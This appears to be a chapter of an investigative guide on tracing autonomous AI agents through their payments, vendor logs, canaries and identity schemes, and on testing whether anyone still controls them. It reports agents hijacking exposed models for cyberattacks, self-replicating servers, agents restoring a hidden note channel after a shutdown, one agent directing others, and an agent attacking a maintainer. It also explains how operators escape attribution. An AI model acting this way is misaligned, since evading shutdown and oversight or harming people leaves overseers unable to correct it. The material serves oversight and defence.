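Here N is the number of copies, σ is the average number of new copies each one makes in a month, and δ is the share that disappear in a month. The population grows whenever σ is greater than δ. If σ is 0.10 and δ is 0.05, 100 copies become about 180 in a year. If people find and remove enough copies to raise δ to 0.15, the 100 copies fall to about 54 in a year.

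These values are only illustrations, and Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of σ. A single cloud provider could not measure it from its own records, because a copy that disappears from its machines may have been shut down or may be running elsewhere.

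## Finding who pays for it

Someone pays for every step an AI agent takes, because its program occupies a server and its model runs on expensive chips. Companies usually keep invoices for years for tax purposes but may delete technical logs within weeks. An investigator who knows where an agent runs can therefore ask the companies involved who has been paying them. The answer may lead to the operator or owner, and it is the main evidence on whether the agent funds itself.

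### One month of bills

Suppose the bicycle shop's agent runs up bills in June of $12 for its server, $120 for calls to the language model and $14 for a year's renewal of the domain name it uses to exchange messages with suppliers. The freelancer pays all of them with one card. The cloud company, the model vendor and the registrar (the company that sells the domain name) each have a record of their own invoice, the account it belongs to and some of the card details. The freelancer's bank has all three payments on one statement. That statement may also show a monthly fee from the bicycle shop, which would link the agent's operator to its owner.

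None of these records is public. The freelancer and the staff who handle billing or fraud at each company can see them. A supplier can complain to the cloud company about the agent but will seldom learn from it who paid. Police have more power. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act lets government agencies subpoena companies that provide remote computing services for a customer's name, address and means of payment, including any card or bank account number.

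A paid bill is weak evidence that anyone is still monitoring the agent, because many hosts charge the same card every month until it expires or its holder cancels. If someone enters a new card after the old one expires, that person wanted the agent to keep running, at least on that day.

### What each payment route reveals

| Route | What the seller learns | Who may be able to name the payer | How it misleads |
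|---|---|---|---|
| Card or bank transfer | The customer's stated name and billing details | The payer's bank | The card may be stolen, or its holder may be paying for someone else's agent |
| Prepaid credit | The original purchase, then a falling balance | The bank or shop behind the purchase | The purchase may be months old, and the buyer may have passed the credit on |
| Cryptocurrency | The sender's address, the amount and the time | An exchange, if the money passed through one | Several people or programs may share one key |
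| x402, a payment protocol for agents | The same details, and the request that the payment was for | An exchange or a company that manages wallets | Buyer and seller may be the same operator |
| Someone else's account or model | A genuine customer's details | The victim's bank | The payer did not order the work |

Cards and bank transfers are the easiest payments to trace because banks must check who their customers are. Prepaid credit can leave a bank record when someone buys it, but each later model call only reduces the balance. A shop that sells a voucher for cash may never learn the buyer's name.

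A cryptocurrency payment is a transfer on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together and that, for most currencies, anyone can read. The ledger shows the amount, the time, and the sending and receiving addresses. An address works like an account number, except that its holder can create it without a bank. Whoever has the matching secret key can sign transfers from that address. The ledger does not show who has the key or whether a person or a program signed a transfer.

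The x402 protocol adds little information about who is paying. When an agent asks a website for something that costs money, the site replies with a price and an address. The agent's program signs an authorisation and sends it back with a repeat of the request. A company called a facilitator then checks the signature and carries out the transfer, usually in USDC, a digital currency that Circle issues and keeps at about one dollar. According to *x402 Specification v2*, the authorisation contains the payer's and recipient's addresses, the amount, the period for which it is valid and a random number that prevents reuse, but it has no field for a name. Sellers can choose to ask buyers to sign in.

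An observer cannot tell from the ledger that a payment used x402. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that the website requests payment off the ledger, so the transfer looks like any other authorised payment in USDC. Circle runs one facilitator service that settles each payment on the ledger and another that combines many payments into a single settlement, so some payments do not appear individually. An investigator would need records from the seller or Circle to separate the combined payments.

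A wallet can also have rules about who may spend from it. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent should not have sole control of a key. It recommends wallets with spending caps, human approval for some payments and a way to revoke the agent's access. If those rules are in a program on the blockchain, outsiders can read them and may learn that someone else can cut the agent off. If the rules are in a company's private software, outsiders see only the payments that went through.

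### How much of the agent economy is real

Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, examined 136.7 million apparent agent payments, worth $44.1 million, made through x402 on the Base blockchain between September 2025 and June 2026. They could not tell from any single payment whether a customer had bought something or an operator had moved money between two of its own wallets, so they traced where the buyers' money came from and where the sellers' takings went.

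In 21.2% of the payments, the money went from a wallet to itself or stayed inside a closed group of wallets. Another 63.8% were between wallets that appeared to be linked, usually because the same address had funded them. Only 15.0% reached anyone outside such a group. The genuine trade could be worth anywhere from $187,861, the amount shown to have reached advertised services, to $20.3 million, the amount the researchers could not prove to be circular.

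Operators have a reason to pay themselves, because public rankings list services by number of payments. Facilitators cover the transaction fees, so climbing the rankings costs almost nothing. In November 2025, three wallets paid themselves about 27 million times in all, then stopped within two seconds of one another. The timing strongly suggests that they had the same owner, though no single payment identified who it was.

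A shared source of money is weaker evidence of a shared operator. Ling and colleagues point out that companies that manage wallets for many customers' agents may fund them all from one account. A seller that sends its revenue back to the address that funded its buyers is much harder to explain innocently. One service received $415,765 through 31.6 million payments and sent 98% of the money back to the address that had funded its buyers.

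The timing of payments is another clue. Ling and colleagues measured how strongly each payer's activity rose and fell over the day, on a scale where 0 means no daily rhythm. The median was 0.79 for customers of advertised services but only 0.08 for wallets in the circular payments. People's working hours seem to influence many of the genuine purchases. But people may not be signing these payments themselves, because an agent that works for someone who sleeps at night would have the same rhythm. An agent that buys data at fixed intervals would have almost no daily rhythm, even if its purchases were genuine.

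### A worked ledger

Under Qu and colleagues' definition, a self-funding agent must cover its running costs. To see whether a ledger can show that it does, suppose the freelancer gives the bicycle shop's agent a wallet of USDC and lets it sell price comparisons to other shops for ten cents each. The agent pays its three June bills from the wallet. On 12 June, $60 arrives from an address that nobody has publicly claimed.

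| Date in June | Entry | Amount | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opening balance | | $30 |
| 1–10 | 280 sales | +$28 | $58 |
| 1–10 | Model calls | −$45 | $13 |
| 11 | Server | −$12 | $1 |
| 12 | Transfer from the unknown address | +$60 | $61 |
| 12–29 | 620 sales | +$62 | $123 |
| 12–29 | Model calls | −$75 | $48 |
| 30 | Domain name for a year | −$14 | $34 |

Whether the agent covered its costs depends on how an observer counts the $60:

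- Sales alone: $90 − $146 = −$56
- Sales and the transfer: $150 − $146 = +$4

Spreading the domain fee over twelve months would reduce the loss in the first line to about $43, so the agent would still fail. One month is also a poor guide to expected revenue, but an observer with a year of similar ledgers would have the same doubt about every top-up.

The transfer came the day after the balance fell to $1, and there are several plausible explanations. The agent may be funded by its own earnings, for example if it moved the $60 from a second wallet that larger customers pay into. The freelancer may instead be watching the balance and topping it up from another wallet. Or the freelancer may have left months ago, after setting a wallet service to add $60 whenever the balance dropped below $5. The ledger entry would be identical in each case, so by the verifiability test, nobody can tell which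 explanation is correct from this wallet's history alone.

Other records could narrow down the possibilities. If the unknown address had received hundreds of small payments from apparently unrelated buyers, the agent would be more likely to be paying its costs from its own earnings. If the $60 came from a cryptocurrency exchange, the exchange probably knows the account holder's name. Its logs may also show whether someone logged in on 12 June or an automatic instruction sent the money, which would help to distinguish an attentive freelancer from an absent one. Those logs are private, so most observers would need the exchange's cooperation or a court's help to see them.

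The observer also has to check the sales. If the unknown address had funded most of the customers' wallets too, the $90 of income might be the freelancer's own money coming back. The observer would then have to look for independent customers, as Ling and colleagues did, and count only those customers' payments.

A wallet may also leave out part of an agent's finances. If the freelancer had paid the model vendor by card, the wallet would show costs of only $26 and a surplus of $64 before the top-up, although the agent would be no closer to supporting itself. An agent can also earn income without funding itself, as happened in *OpenLife* (2026), an experiment with agents that are supposed to cover their own costs. An agent called sami published a book of its own essays, and a stranger bought it for $5 in mid-June. This was the first money any agent in the project had earned outside an assigned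 task, but the agents still depended on an outside subsidy.

A wallet can also leave out income, because an agent whose wallet makes a loss may have income in another one. An observer therefore needs the host's and the model vendor's invoices to establish the costs, and some reason to believe there are no other wallets. Of the four grades of evidence, self-funding usually falls in the grade that requires another party's records.

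### Why a surplus does not show independence

An agent with a confirmed surplus may still be under close control, because its operator can shut down the model or the server, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out. The open-source project Automaton aims to build agents that pay for their own servers, on the principle that "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." Its creator, Sigil, has also been buying servers for a hosting service called Conway Cloud. An automaton that rents a server there would be paying its own designer, who could disconnect it even if it paid on time.

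A program also doesn't need a language model to rent a server. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes a network of programs that buy their own servers with Bitcoin after a person has started the first one. From then on, only economic settings inherited from earlier programs control them. The researchers tested the programs only on replicas of the Bitcoin network and the server market. A cloud company that received payments from such a program could easily mistake it for an AI agent or a person with a small website.

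### When the bill goes to a victim

Some agents pay nothing because they use other people's accounts or machines. In October 2026, the security company Symantec described an agent built to find AI models that anyone on the internet could reach and use them to plan attacks. According to *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026), its instructions allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval, including breaking into systems, stealing passwords and installing software that mines cryptocurrency.

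Symantec had captured the instructions that summer with a honeypot that posed as an unprotected AI service. The agent's operators sent the honeypot their entire prompt, expecting a real model to carry it out. The honeypot did not run the agent's tools, so the capture is good evidence of what the operators wanted but not of what the agent achieved elsewhere.

Who pays depends on what the agent takes over. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) lists self-hosted models, forgotten test systems and gateways to companies' paid accounts among the targets. The owner of a self-hosted model pays for the electricity and loses processing time, perhaps without noticing. If the agent gets in through a gateway or a stolen key, the model vendor charges the victim for every call. The vendor's billing records then accurately show whose account was charged,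 but not who is operating the agent. Operators use other people's accounts partly to avoid the charges, and also to stay anonymous and avoid having their own accounts closed.

An investigator should ask the account holder about the activity before treating them as the operator. A denial is not conclusive, because a real operator could also claim that someone had stolen the key. A sudden rise in the bill makes the claim more believable, and a complaint the holder made before anyone asked questions is stronger evidence.

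The proceeds may be harder to trace than the costs. A day after the honeypot received the prompt, it received a request from a different address with a script for mining Monero. Monero's ledger conceals wallet addresses and amounts, so an observer could not trace the earnings as they could in the USDC example.

If the self-funding formula is applied literally, an agent that pays for nothing breaks even without earning anything, because its costs are zero. The formula has to include what the victims pay, or theft will count as self-sufficiency. Symantec's agent also had operators who told it what to do. They had named one of its modes "Skynet", after the computer system that turns against humanity in the Terminator films, but the agent was following their instructions when it worked without approval.

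Attackers have many exposed models to choose from. Sysdig, a cloud security company, cites a count of about 175,000 publicly exposed copies of Ollama, a program for running language models, in more than 130 countries. On 12 June 2026, Sysdig observed an attacker using an exposed model to direct an automated hacking tool. Symantec's honeypot logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but this total doesn't measure the number of AI agents, because most of the requests were scans, attempts with stolen keys and searches for exposed files.

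### Identity checks on cloud customers

Payment records would be more useful if every host had to identify its customers. On 29 January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule requiring this of US cloud providers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024) described the rule as a way to detect foreign cyberattacks and prevent the use of American services against the United States. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services*, each provider would have needed a written programme for identifying customers. Providers would also have had to report certain foreign customers training powerful AI models.

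The proposal rested on a 2021 executive order about cyberattacks and on parts of President Biden's order on AI, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*. President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as neither enacted nor finalised, based on a copy from March 2025. Without such a rule, a US cloud company can largely decide how much to ask of a new customer, subject to other laws such as sanctions. For domain names, the European Union's NIS2 directive requires member states to make registrars collect and verify their customers' contact details.

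The American proposal would have helped only with some agents. It covered foreign customers of companies that rent out computing power, so an investigator could not have used it to find out who was paying a model vendor. A check when someone opens an account also does not show who controls the agent a year later.

Some agents may eventually pass the checks themselves. In 2025, UK AISI's *RepliBench* found that leading models were good at renting servers and handling cryptocurrency but failed completely at an identity check that required a selfie and a matching ID. UK AISI expected later models to do much better on that check because image generation had improved since the tests. An agent on a hijacked account can skip the check, since the account's owner has already passed it.

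## Tracing the agent to an account and an owner

Suppose the bicycle shop's agent orders 4,000 inner tubes from a supplier, then sends an abusive email when the supplier asks for confirmation. The supplier has the order, the email and the times they arrived. The model vendor has records of the calls that generated both, under the freelancer's account. But the supplier doesn't know which vendor to ask, and the vendor has no reason to pick these calls out from millions of others.

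In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) call tracing an agent to its account and owner "agent attribution", and believe they are the first to define it as a security problem. The affected person sees what the agent does but not its model calls, while the vendor sees the calls but not what the agent does with the replies, so neither can match the two sets of records alone.

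The usual ways of tracing someone online don't identify an agent's account with the model vendor. An internet address leads to a host, and a throwaway email account doesn't show who pays for the model. Bot detection may show that an agent is present but not whose it is. A court can order a vendor to open its records, but somebody first has to tell the court which vendor and roughly which session.

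Many business agents name their operator. The shop's agent puts the shop's name on its orders, so the supplier would just telephone the shop. Chocron and colleagues' claim that agents are anonymous by default is therefore too strong for these agents, though they argue that agents act through the same generic interfaces as everyone else and that nothing obliges them to name an operator. The lack of an obligation matters when the name is missing or false, or when the shop says it has never heard of the order.

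### The canary protocol

A canary is distinctive content that someone places where an agent will read it. When the agent sends it to its model, the canary appears in the vendor's log next to the account that made the call. The stolen credentials that connected Hugging Face's investigation with OpenAI's in July accidentally served as a canary.

In the protocol that Chocron and colleagues propose, victims do not contact vendors themselves. They report to an authority, such as a police agency or a company that the vendor has registered and can audit. This limits the vendor's workload and makes it harder for people to use the system to unmask strangers. For the inner tubes, it would work as follows:

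1. The authority reads the supplier's report, composes a canary and puts it in something the agent will read, such as a reply to the abusive email. It notes the time.
2. It sends the canary and the time to every participating vendor, since it may not know whose model the agent uses.
3. Each vendor searches the sessions that were active around that time.
4. A vendor that finds a match reviews it. The vendor can then warn or suspend the account holder, or give the account details to the authority if the law allows.

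If the authority cannot write to the agent, it has to guess where the agent will go next, leave the canary there, and record when something reads it. This is easy if the agent checks the same page every hour and harder if it only tends to pick a certain kind of target. The study has not fully tested this indirect method.

A long enough passage from a message the agent has already read can serve as a canary, so it isn't always necessary to plant one. The supplier's original request for confirmation might be enough. The wording of the abusive email might also work, because vendors can log the model's replies as well as its prompts.

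A *lexical* canary is an exact piece of text, such as a random string or an invented order reference, that the vendor can find with an ordinary text search. A *semantic* canary is a feature of the content, such as a habit of speech or a type of page layout, that the vendor needs a classifier to recognise. Chocron and colleagues recommend a single lexical canary when the operator is probably not hiding, and several canaries tied to information the agent needs for its task when the operator may be hiding.

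One semantic canary would identify nobody, because plenty of unrelated customers write in an irritated tone or ask rhetorical questions. The authority therefore plants k of them, and the vendor reports a session only if it finds at least m. Suppose that each canary turns up by chance in 0.5% of unrelated sessions, independently of the others, and that the authority plants nine. The probability that an unrelated session matches is then

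P(at least m matches) = Σ C(9, j) × 0.005ʲ × 0.995⁹⁻ʲ, summed from j = m to 9

If 100,000 unrelated sessions fall within the time window, the vendor should expect this many false matches:

| Matches required (m) | Unrelated sessions that match |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4,411 |
| 2 | 88 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.008 |

Halving the window roughly halves these numbers. Raising m reduces them much faster but also makes the vendor miss more of the sessions it is looking for.

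A long random canary string almost never turns up by coincidence, but it can still lead to the wrong account because other people may read the same text. If the supplier pastes the whole exchange into a chatbot to ask for advice, the canary will appear in the supplier's own session. The vendor can usually identify the right account by checking which of the matching sessions also produced the abusive email.

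### How well it worked in tests

Chocron and colleagues tested the method on conversations, web pages and hacking exercises. They acted as the vendor themselves instead of using a commercial vendor's logs.

For the conversations, a language model wrote chats and forum threads based on 21 ordinary uses of agents, such as customer support, and 21 malicious ones, such as scams. For the web tests, the researchers planted canaries in 10,000 English pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. In the hacking exercises, an agent had to find a hidden piece of text on each of 15 websites built for the purpose. The last row of the table comes from a later repeat of these exercises with a larger set of semantic canaries.

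| Test | Canaries planted | Matches required | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations, lexical | 1 | 1 | Nearly all | Almost none |
| Chats, semantic | 20 | 7 | Nearly all | About 1% |
| Forum threads, semantic | 20 | 13 | About 73% | About 1% |
| Web pages, semantic | 5 | 3 | Nearly all | None of about 7,000 |
| Hacking exercises, semantic | 7 | 5 | All | 3.8% |

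Forum threads were harder than chats because they were longer, which gave unrelated threads more chances to contain matching features. On the web, an agent may shorten a page before its model sees it, so a canary can disappear even if nobody tries to remove it. Each lexical canary in the visible text still survived the harshest ordinary shortening method more than 60% of the time. Detection rates fell when operators tried to avoid being traced.

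The false matches are more worrying than the misses. At a rate of 3.8%, a window of 100,000 sessions would give the vendor about 3,800 false matches to review. The classifier's errors also clustered. It reported an average of 6.3 of the 28 possible features in unmarked sessions. If those errors had been independent, only about 0.8% of unmarked sessions would have reached five matches out of seven. The measured rate was nearly five times as high.

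Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the classifier's setting for this test after seeing the results. With one stricter setting, false matches fell to 0.7%, but the classifier found only 84% of the marked sessions. The test on web pages produced no false matches in 7,000 pages, but the true rate could still be about 0.04%, or 40 sessions in 100,000.

Given these numbers, the semantic method is suited to drawing up a list of suspects, which is how the study presents it. The vendor ranks the matching sessions, and its staff review the top candidates before anyone acts. A lexical match is much stronger evidence, so it makes sense for an authority to try lexical matching first.

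The search itself seems feasible. The researchers looked for lexical canaries in collections of 2,000 to 13,000 sessions. Searching the tokens in which vendors already store text was about twice as fast as searching letter by letter. The amount of computation depends on the number of sessions in the window, not the size of the whole log, and can be split across many machines. But a large vendor would have far more than 13,000 sessions to search, and would also have to run a classifier on each one to find semantic canaries.

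### Agents the protocol cannot trace

The protocol cannot trace an agent that uses a self-hosted model, because no vendor logs its calls. It does cover open models that a vendor runs for customers. Chocron and colleagues argue that even capable attackers accept depending on a vendor to get better models, and cite Anthropic's report that a suspected Chinese state group used the company's Claude Code agent against about 30 targets. But Anthropic could report that campaign because the attackers were using its service, so such cases are weak evidence of how many attackers run their own models.

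Vendors must also still have the logs and be willing to search them. The protocol assumes that they search honestly and don't warn the operator. That is a lot to assume when the agent belongs to the vendor, as it did in July, because the vendor would be investigating itself.

If every vendor reports finding nothing, the authority learns very little, because the agent may use a self-hosted model or a vendor outside the scheme, or the canary may never have reached the model.

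### Identifying agents in advance

The alternative is to label agents before anything goes wrong. Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI and colleagues have developed this idea in several papers. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes identifiers that link an action to an agent and to its user, developer and deployer. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) would give an ID to each instance, such as a single chat session, much as each Boeing 747 has its own registration. A website could then block one misbehaving copy of an agent without blocking the others. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that IDs could help trace incidents, but warns that attackers could use them to target particular agents and their users.

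*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a profile containing a fingerprint of the model's weights and a field for the owner's identifier. The fingerprint can't single out one agent, because every agent built on the same release would share it. People can generate owner identifiers with cryptography, without a central registry, so matching identifiers can show that two agents have the same declared owner. To find out who that owner is, somebody trustworthy still has to connect the identifier to a name.

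Signed web requests are closer to everyday use. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on them. In *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, Meunier and Major (2026) describe a method in which the request includes the location of the sender's public keys. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) favours signatures because they would let any operator prove what it is without owning a block of internet addresses.

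The group's charter, IETF's *Web Bot Auth*, set April 2026 as the target for submitting the main specifications for approval. The version Meunier and Major published on 1 September was still a working draft. The charter also leaves identifying the person who uses an agent and telling non-participating bots from ordinary visitors out of scope, though an investigator would care about both.

A signature therefore identifies a company more often than an owner. *The age of agents*, by Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, explains that a traditional bot works for one company, whereas an agent that books a flight works for the person who asked for it. Only the agent service knows who that person is. Still, a signature shows the victim which company to ask, so the authority would not have to send its request to every vendor.

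Other proposals deliberately reveal less. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) describes a way for websites to separate wanted from unwanted bots without linking a request to a particular sender. Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* describes tokens that let a site that already knows a person vouch for their agent without identifying the person. These methods protect privacy and may be all a website needs to control its traffic, but they don't give an investigator a name to follow up.

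So far, few agents identify themselves in any of these ways. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents and found that seven published a stable name and address range that websites could check. Six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers on home or local connections. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Most of the 30 did not tell people by default that they were dealing with an AI.

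Registers of AI systems cover even less of what an investigator needs. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that the European Union requires providers of certain high-risk AI systems to register them in a database, but that this requirement probably doesn't cover most agents. An entry records only that a system exists and who provides it, so if the supplier had an email from an unnamed agent, it would have nothing to look up. The legal scholar Kevin Werbach has proposed a broader, tiered registration system for agents, modelled on company law.

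An ID requires the operator's cooperation but is available from the agent's first action. If an operator never registered anything, a canary can still expose them, but only after someone has noticed a problem, and usually only while the agent is still reading messages.

### From the account to the owner

Even if a vendor finds the session in which its model wrote the abusive email, the account belongs to the freelancer, while the shop owns the agent. The vendor may never have heard of the shop, and the investigator needs the freelancer's contract or invoices to link the account to it.

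A company account can conceal which of hundreds of colleagues is responsible. The vendor may see only one key that a whole department uses, and only the company can tell which employee or program made the call. If a family or small team shares a login, the times and addresses of its use may narrow down who was responsible. When access is resold, the original model vendor's customer is the reseller, and only the reseller knows who made the call. Chocron and colleagues avoid this problem by treating resellers as vendors, so an authority using their protocol should include resellers in its request.

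If the account was stolen, the registered customer is another victim. Even when the account holder does run the agent, a stranger may have planted instructions on a web page that the agent read. The investigator can then find the right account and owner and still blame the wrong person for what happened. The owner can at least stop the agent, which may be more urgent than assigning blame.

Investigators usually need legal powers to take these steps. US agencies can get a customer's name and payment details with a subpoena, but they generally need a warrant for the content of stored messages. The law is less settled on prompts sent to a language model. The name on file may be only what the customer typed, since no general US rule requires cloud companies to check it.

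A private victim, who lacks police powers, can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court for permission to subpoena the companies involved. American courts often require evidence that the claim has substance before they unmask an anonymous speaker. A New Jersey appeals court set out an influential version of this test in *Dendrite v. Doe* in 2001. Each subpoena may only lead to another company, perhaps in another country, while the logs get older.

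### The search for MJ Rathbun's operator

Scott Shambaugh, the Matplotlib maintainer whom an AI agent attacked in February 2026, had no such powers and no name to start from. The agent, MJ Rathbun, used a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun. Willison (2026) noticed a row of crustacean emoji on its profile, which pointed to OpenClaw. Many people were running that software, so the clue did not identify the agent's owner.

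On The Shamblog, Shambaugh asked everyone with an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs. The request was sensible because an owner who had stopped paying attention might not have known. Nobody came forward at first, and the agent went on submitting code and writing blog posts.

In one comment, the agent wrote that its operator had told it, after the attack, not to waste effort arguing with maintainers, but it also wrote that it had deployed itself and given itself this guidance. Shambaugh advised readers not to rely on the comment.

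GitHub had the account's registration details, and the model vendors had records of the agent's calls, but Shambaugh could not see either. A canary would have suited this case because, according to the operator's later statement, the agent regularly checked GitHub for mentions of itself and replied to them. An authority could have left a comment containing a random string for the vendors to search for. Shambaugh's comment rejecting the code might also have worked, as long as the vendors searched only the hours before the story spread and readers began pasting the comment into chatbots. The operator used models from several vendors, but a match at any one of them could have led to an account.

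None of this happened, and the operator came forward voluntarily. In an anonymous statement on the agent's blog, the operator described the project as a "social experiment" and said that the agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept the operator's personal data separate. The post showed that its writer had access to the blog, but the agent also had access and could in principle have invented an operator.

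The Shamblog gives several reasons to think that a person wrote the statement. The statement had spelling mistakes and a more rambling style than the agent's posts. Its apostrophes were curly, while the agent's were straight, which suggests that someone drafted it in a word processor. It also included the file that defined the agent's personality, which matched the version the agent published except for a few missing lines at the end. These details make it very likely that MJ Rathbun had a human operator, but the public still doesn't know who that is.

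### What a failed search shows

A failed search for an agent's owner is weak evidence that it has none, though an observer might have concluded that MJ Rathbun had no owner during the days when nobody claimed it. Suppose that 1% of the agents investigators look into have no owner, and that a search finds an existing owner 60% of the time. Out of 10,000 agents, the search would fail for all 100 that have no owner and for 3,960 (40%) of the 9,900 that do. Only about 2.5% of the agents for which the search failed would have no owner.

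P(no owner, given a failed search) = 100 ÷ (100 + 3,960) ≈ 2.5%

The failed search has more than doubled the probability that the agent has no owner, but it is still about 40 times more likely that the agent has an owner whom the investigator missed. A single failed search would make the two equally likely only if it could find about 99% of existing owners.

Repeated searches help if they are independent. After two failures the probability rises to about 6%, after three to 14%, and after five to 50%. But the same obstacle often causes several searches to fail. If an agent uses a self-hosted model, no vendor will have a record of it, so negative answers from ten vendors are hardly stronger evidence than an answer from one.

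The 1% is an assumption, and it depends on what counts as having an owner. In TechRadar's *When the attacker has no human left to catch*, Richard Werner of the security company Trend Micro points out, about the July intrusion, that an agent can work without supervision and still have an owner. An owner's death or bankruptcy doesn't necessarily leave an agent without one either, because the law normally passes property to heirs, creditors or the state. There may therefore be hardly any agents that legally belong to nobody, even if agents that nobody is looking after are fairly common.

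The best evidence that an agent has lost its owner would come from identifying the owner and learning what happened to them. Suppose an investigator traces the bicycle shop's agent to the freelancer and the shop, then learns that the freelancer has died, the shop has closed and the server is paid up until next June. This is far more convincing than finding no name at all. The investigator would still need to find out who inherited the passwords and whether that person could control the agent.

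## Testing whether anyone still controls it

A person can own an agent without being able to control it. If the bicycle shop's freelancer has died, an heir may own the server account but not know the password, while a former colleague who knows it could shut the agent down. An investigator can test for control by asking whether anyone can stop the agent, whether anyone is watching it and whether anyone is giving it instructions.

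### The parts of control

| Part of control | Evidence for it | How the evidence misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can stop the agent | A recent, deliberate stop | The password may have changed since; the stop may have missed some copies |
| Someone is watching it | Logins to its control panel; quick repairs when it breaks | A monitoring program may log in and make the repairs |
| Someone is giving it instructions | Changes of task; new prompts in the model vendor's log | The prompts may come from a timer or another agent |

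The ability to stop an agent leaves no record until someone uses it. If the freelancer last logged in to the server in March, the host's records are the same whether the freelancer still has a working password or lost it in April.

A successful stop shows only that someone could stop the agents at that time. On 5 July 2026, OpenAI took the server hosting its agents' message board offline and revoked the agents' credentials, and staff then blocked the weaknesses they knew about. A day after the hacking tests resumed, agents had found a new way to leave one another notes. A stop can also be incomplete. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work with the prototype's family of models, but on 29 July they had to shut down another version they had overlooked.

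Watching an agent leaves even fewer records. An operator who reads the agent's daily summary on a phone may never log in to the server. Someone may also watch and decide to do nothing, as OpenAI's on-call staff did when they let a hacking test continue after the alert on 27 June. It would have looked to an outsider as if nobody had noticed.

An agent can be following instructions that came from another agent rather than a person. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how one agent in the Hugging Face incident took charge of others. It handed out hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the message board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it.

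A host that rents out the only server an agent runs on can always switch the server off, so the host mainly needs to know whether anyone else can stop the agent. Someone with access to the agent's money may have partial control. Qu and colleagues point out that if an agent's copies share a wallet with their developer, the developer can hinder them by withdrawing the funds.

### Notifying the account holder

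The mildest check is to write to the account holder and set a deadline for a reply. If the agent is attacking someone, the host should suspend it before making enquiries.

Before sending the notice, the host should preserve its logs and, if the law and the customer's contract allow, copy the machine's disk and memory. It can store the copy without reading it. The notice may prompt a dishonest operator, or an agent that can read the mailbox, to delete everything. If OpenAI's responders had deleted the files in the agents' outside storage account in July without first preserving them, they would have destroyed the credentials that connected their investigation with Hugging Face's.

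The deadline should allow for busy people. Suppose a customer who does look after an agent has a 20% chance of reading and answering the notice on any working day. The chance of a reply within n days is then

P(reply) = 1 − 0.8ⁿ

By this calculation, about 49% of these customers would respond within three days and 89% within ten. With a three-day deadline, the host would wrongly suspect about half of them of having abandoned their agents. If a price-comparison agent isn't causing problems, the host can wait the extra week.

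A detailed reply suggests that someone reads the account's mail, but not that they can control the agent. The bicycle shop's agent already exchanges emails with suppliers, so it may have written the reply itself. The host can reduce this risk by calling the number on the billing record. Silence is weak evidence of abandonment, because the notice may be in a spam folder or have gone to an old address.

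The account holder may also reply truthfully that they don't run an agent, as Modal's customer could have done in July. That customer could have deprived OpenAI's agents of a base by closing the open endpoint, but could not have stopped them.

A notice worded as a question rather than an accusation does little harm to an innocent customer. It should never include a request for a password, because criminals send messages like that.

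### Asking for an agreed change

If someone replies, the host can ask them to show that they control the agent. For example, it could ask the freelancer to pause the agent from two to three o'clock on Thursday, then check whether the agent's calls to the model vendor stop.

The host should choose the time at random. If the agent is normally idle for one hour in six, it has a one-in-six chance of being idle in the chosen hour anyway. The chance of this happening in three independently chosen hours is (1/6)³, or about 0.5%. The host should also make the request by telephone or some other route that the agent cannot read, because otherwise the agent might carry out the change itself.

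A successful demonstration shows that the person could stop the agent, or get someone else to stop it, on the day of the test. It doesn't show that the person is entitled to do so, because a thief who had taken over the account could pass the same test. It also doesn't reveal who the person is. MJ Rathbun's operator apparently stopped the agent at Scott Shambaugh's request but stayed anonymous.

A demonstration also doesn't show whether anyone pays attention to the agent between tests. *Governable Individuals* (2026), a paper on robots that keep learning after they enter service, warns that if a system asks an operator for a signature too often, signing "degrades into ritual". It suggests a lighter signature for routine changes within limits the operator has already approved, and a fuller one for anything new. To test attention, a host could phone the operator and ask what the agent has been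 doing this week, since someone who has been watching should have a rough idea.

The host learns the most when the customer tries in good faith to pause the agent and fails. If the shop's owner discovers that only the freelancer had the password, the host has good evidence that the owner can't control the agent, though the freelancer still might. A refusal to try is harder to interpret, because some customers will object to their cloud company asking them to prove anything.

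An hour's pause will cost most businesses very little. The main risk is losing evidence. Restarting an agent may erase notes that it kept only in memory, and advance notice of the pause gives a guilty operator time to remove evidence.

### Suspending one resource

If nobody replies or the demonstration fails, the host can withdraw one thing the agent needs and see who or what reacts. The host should choose something it can quickly restore, such as the server's outgoing internet connection, and leave everything else alone. If it cut the connection just as the vendor closed the agent's account, neither company could tell which loss caused the reaction.

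The method used to stop or disconnect an agent affects what evidence survives. Freezing its virtual machine keeps the contents of memory, whereas shutting the machine down usually loses whatever the agent had not written to disk. Cutting the connection leaves the agent running, so it may overwrite its own records.

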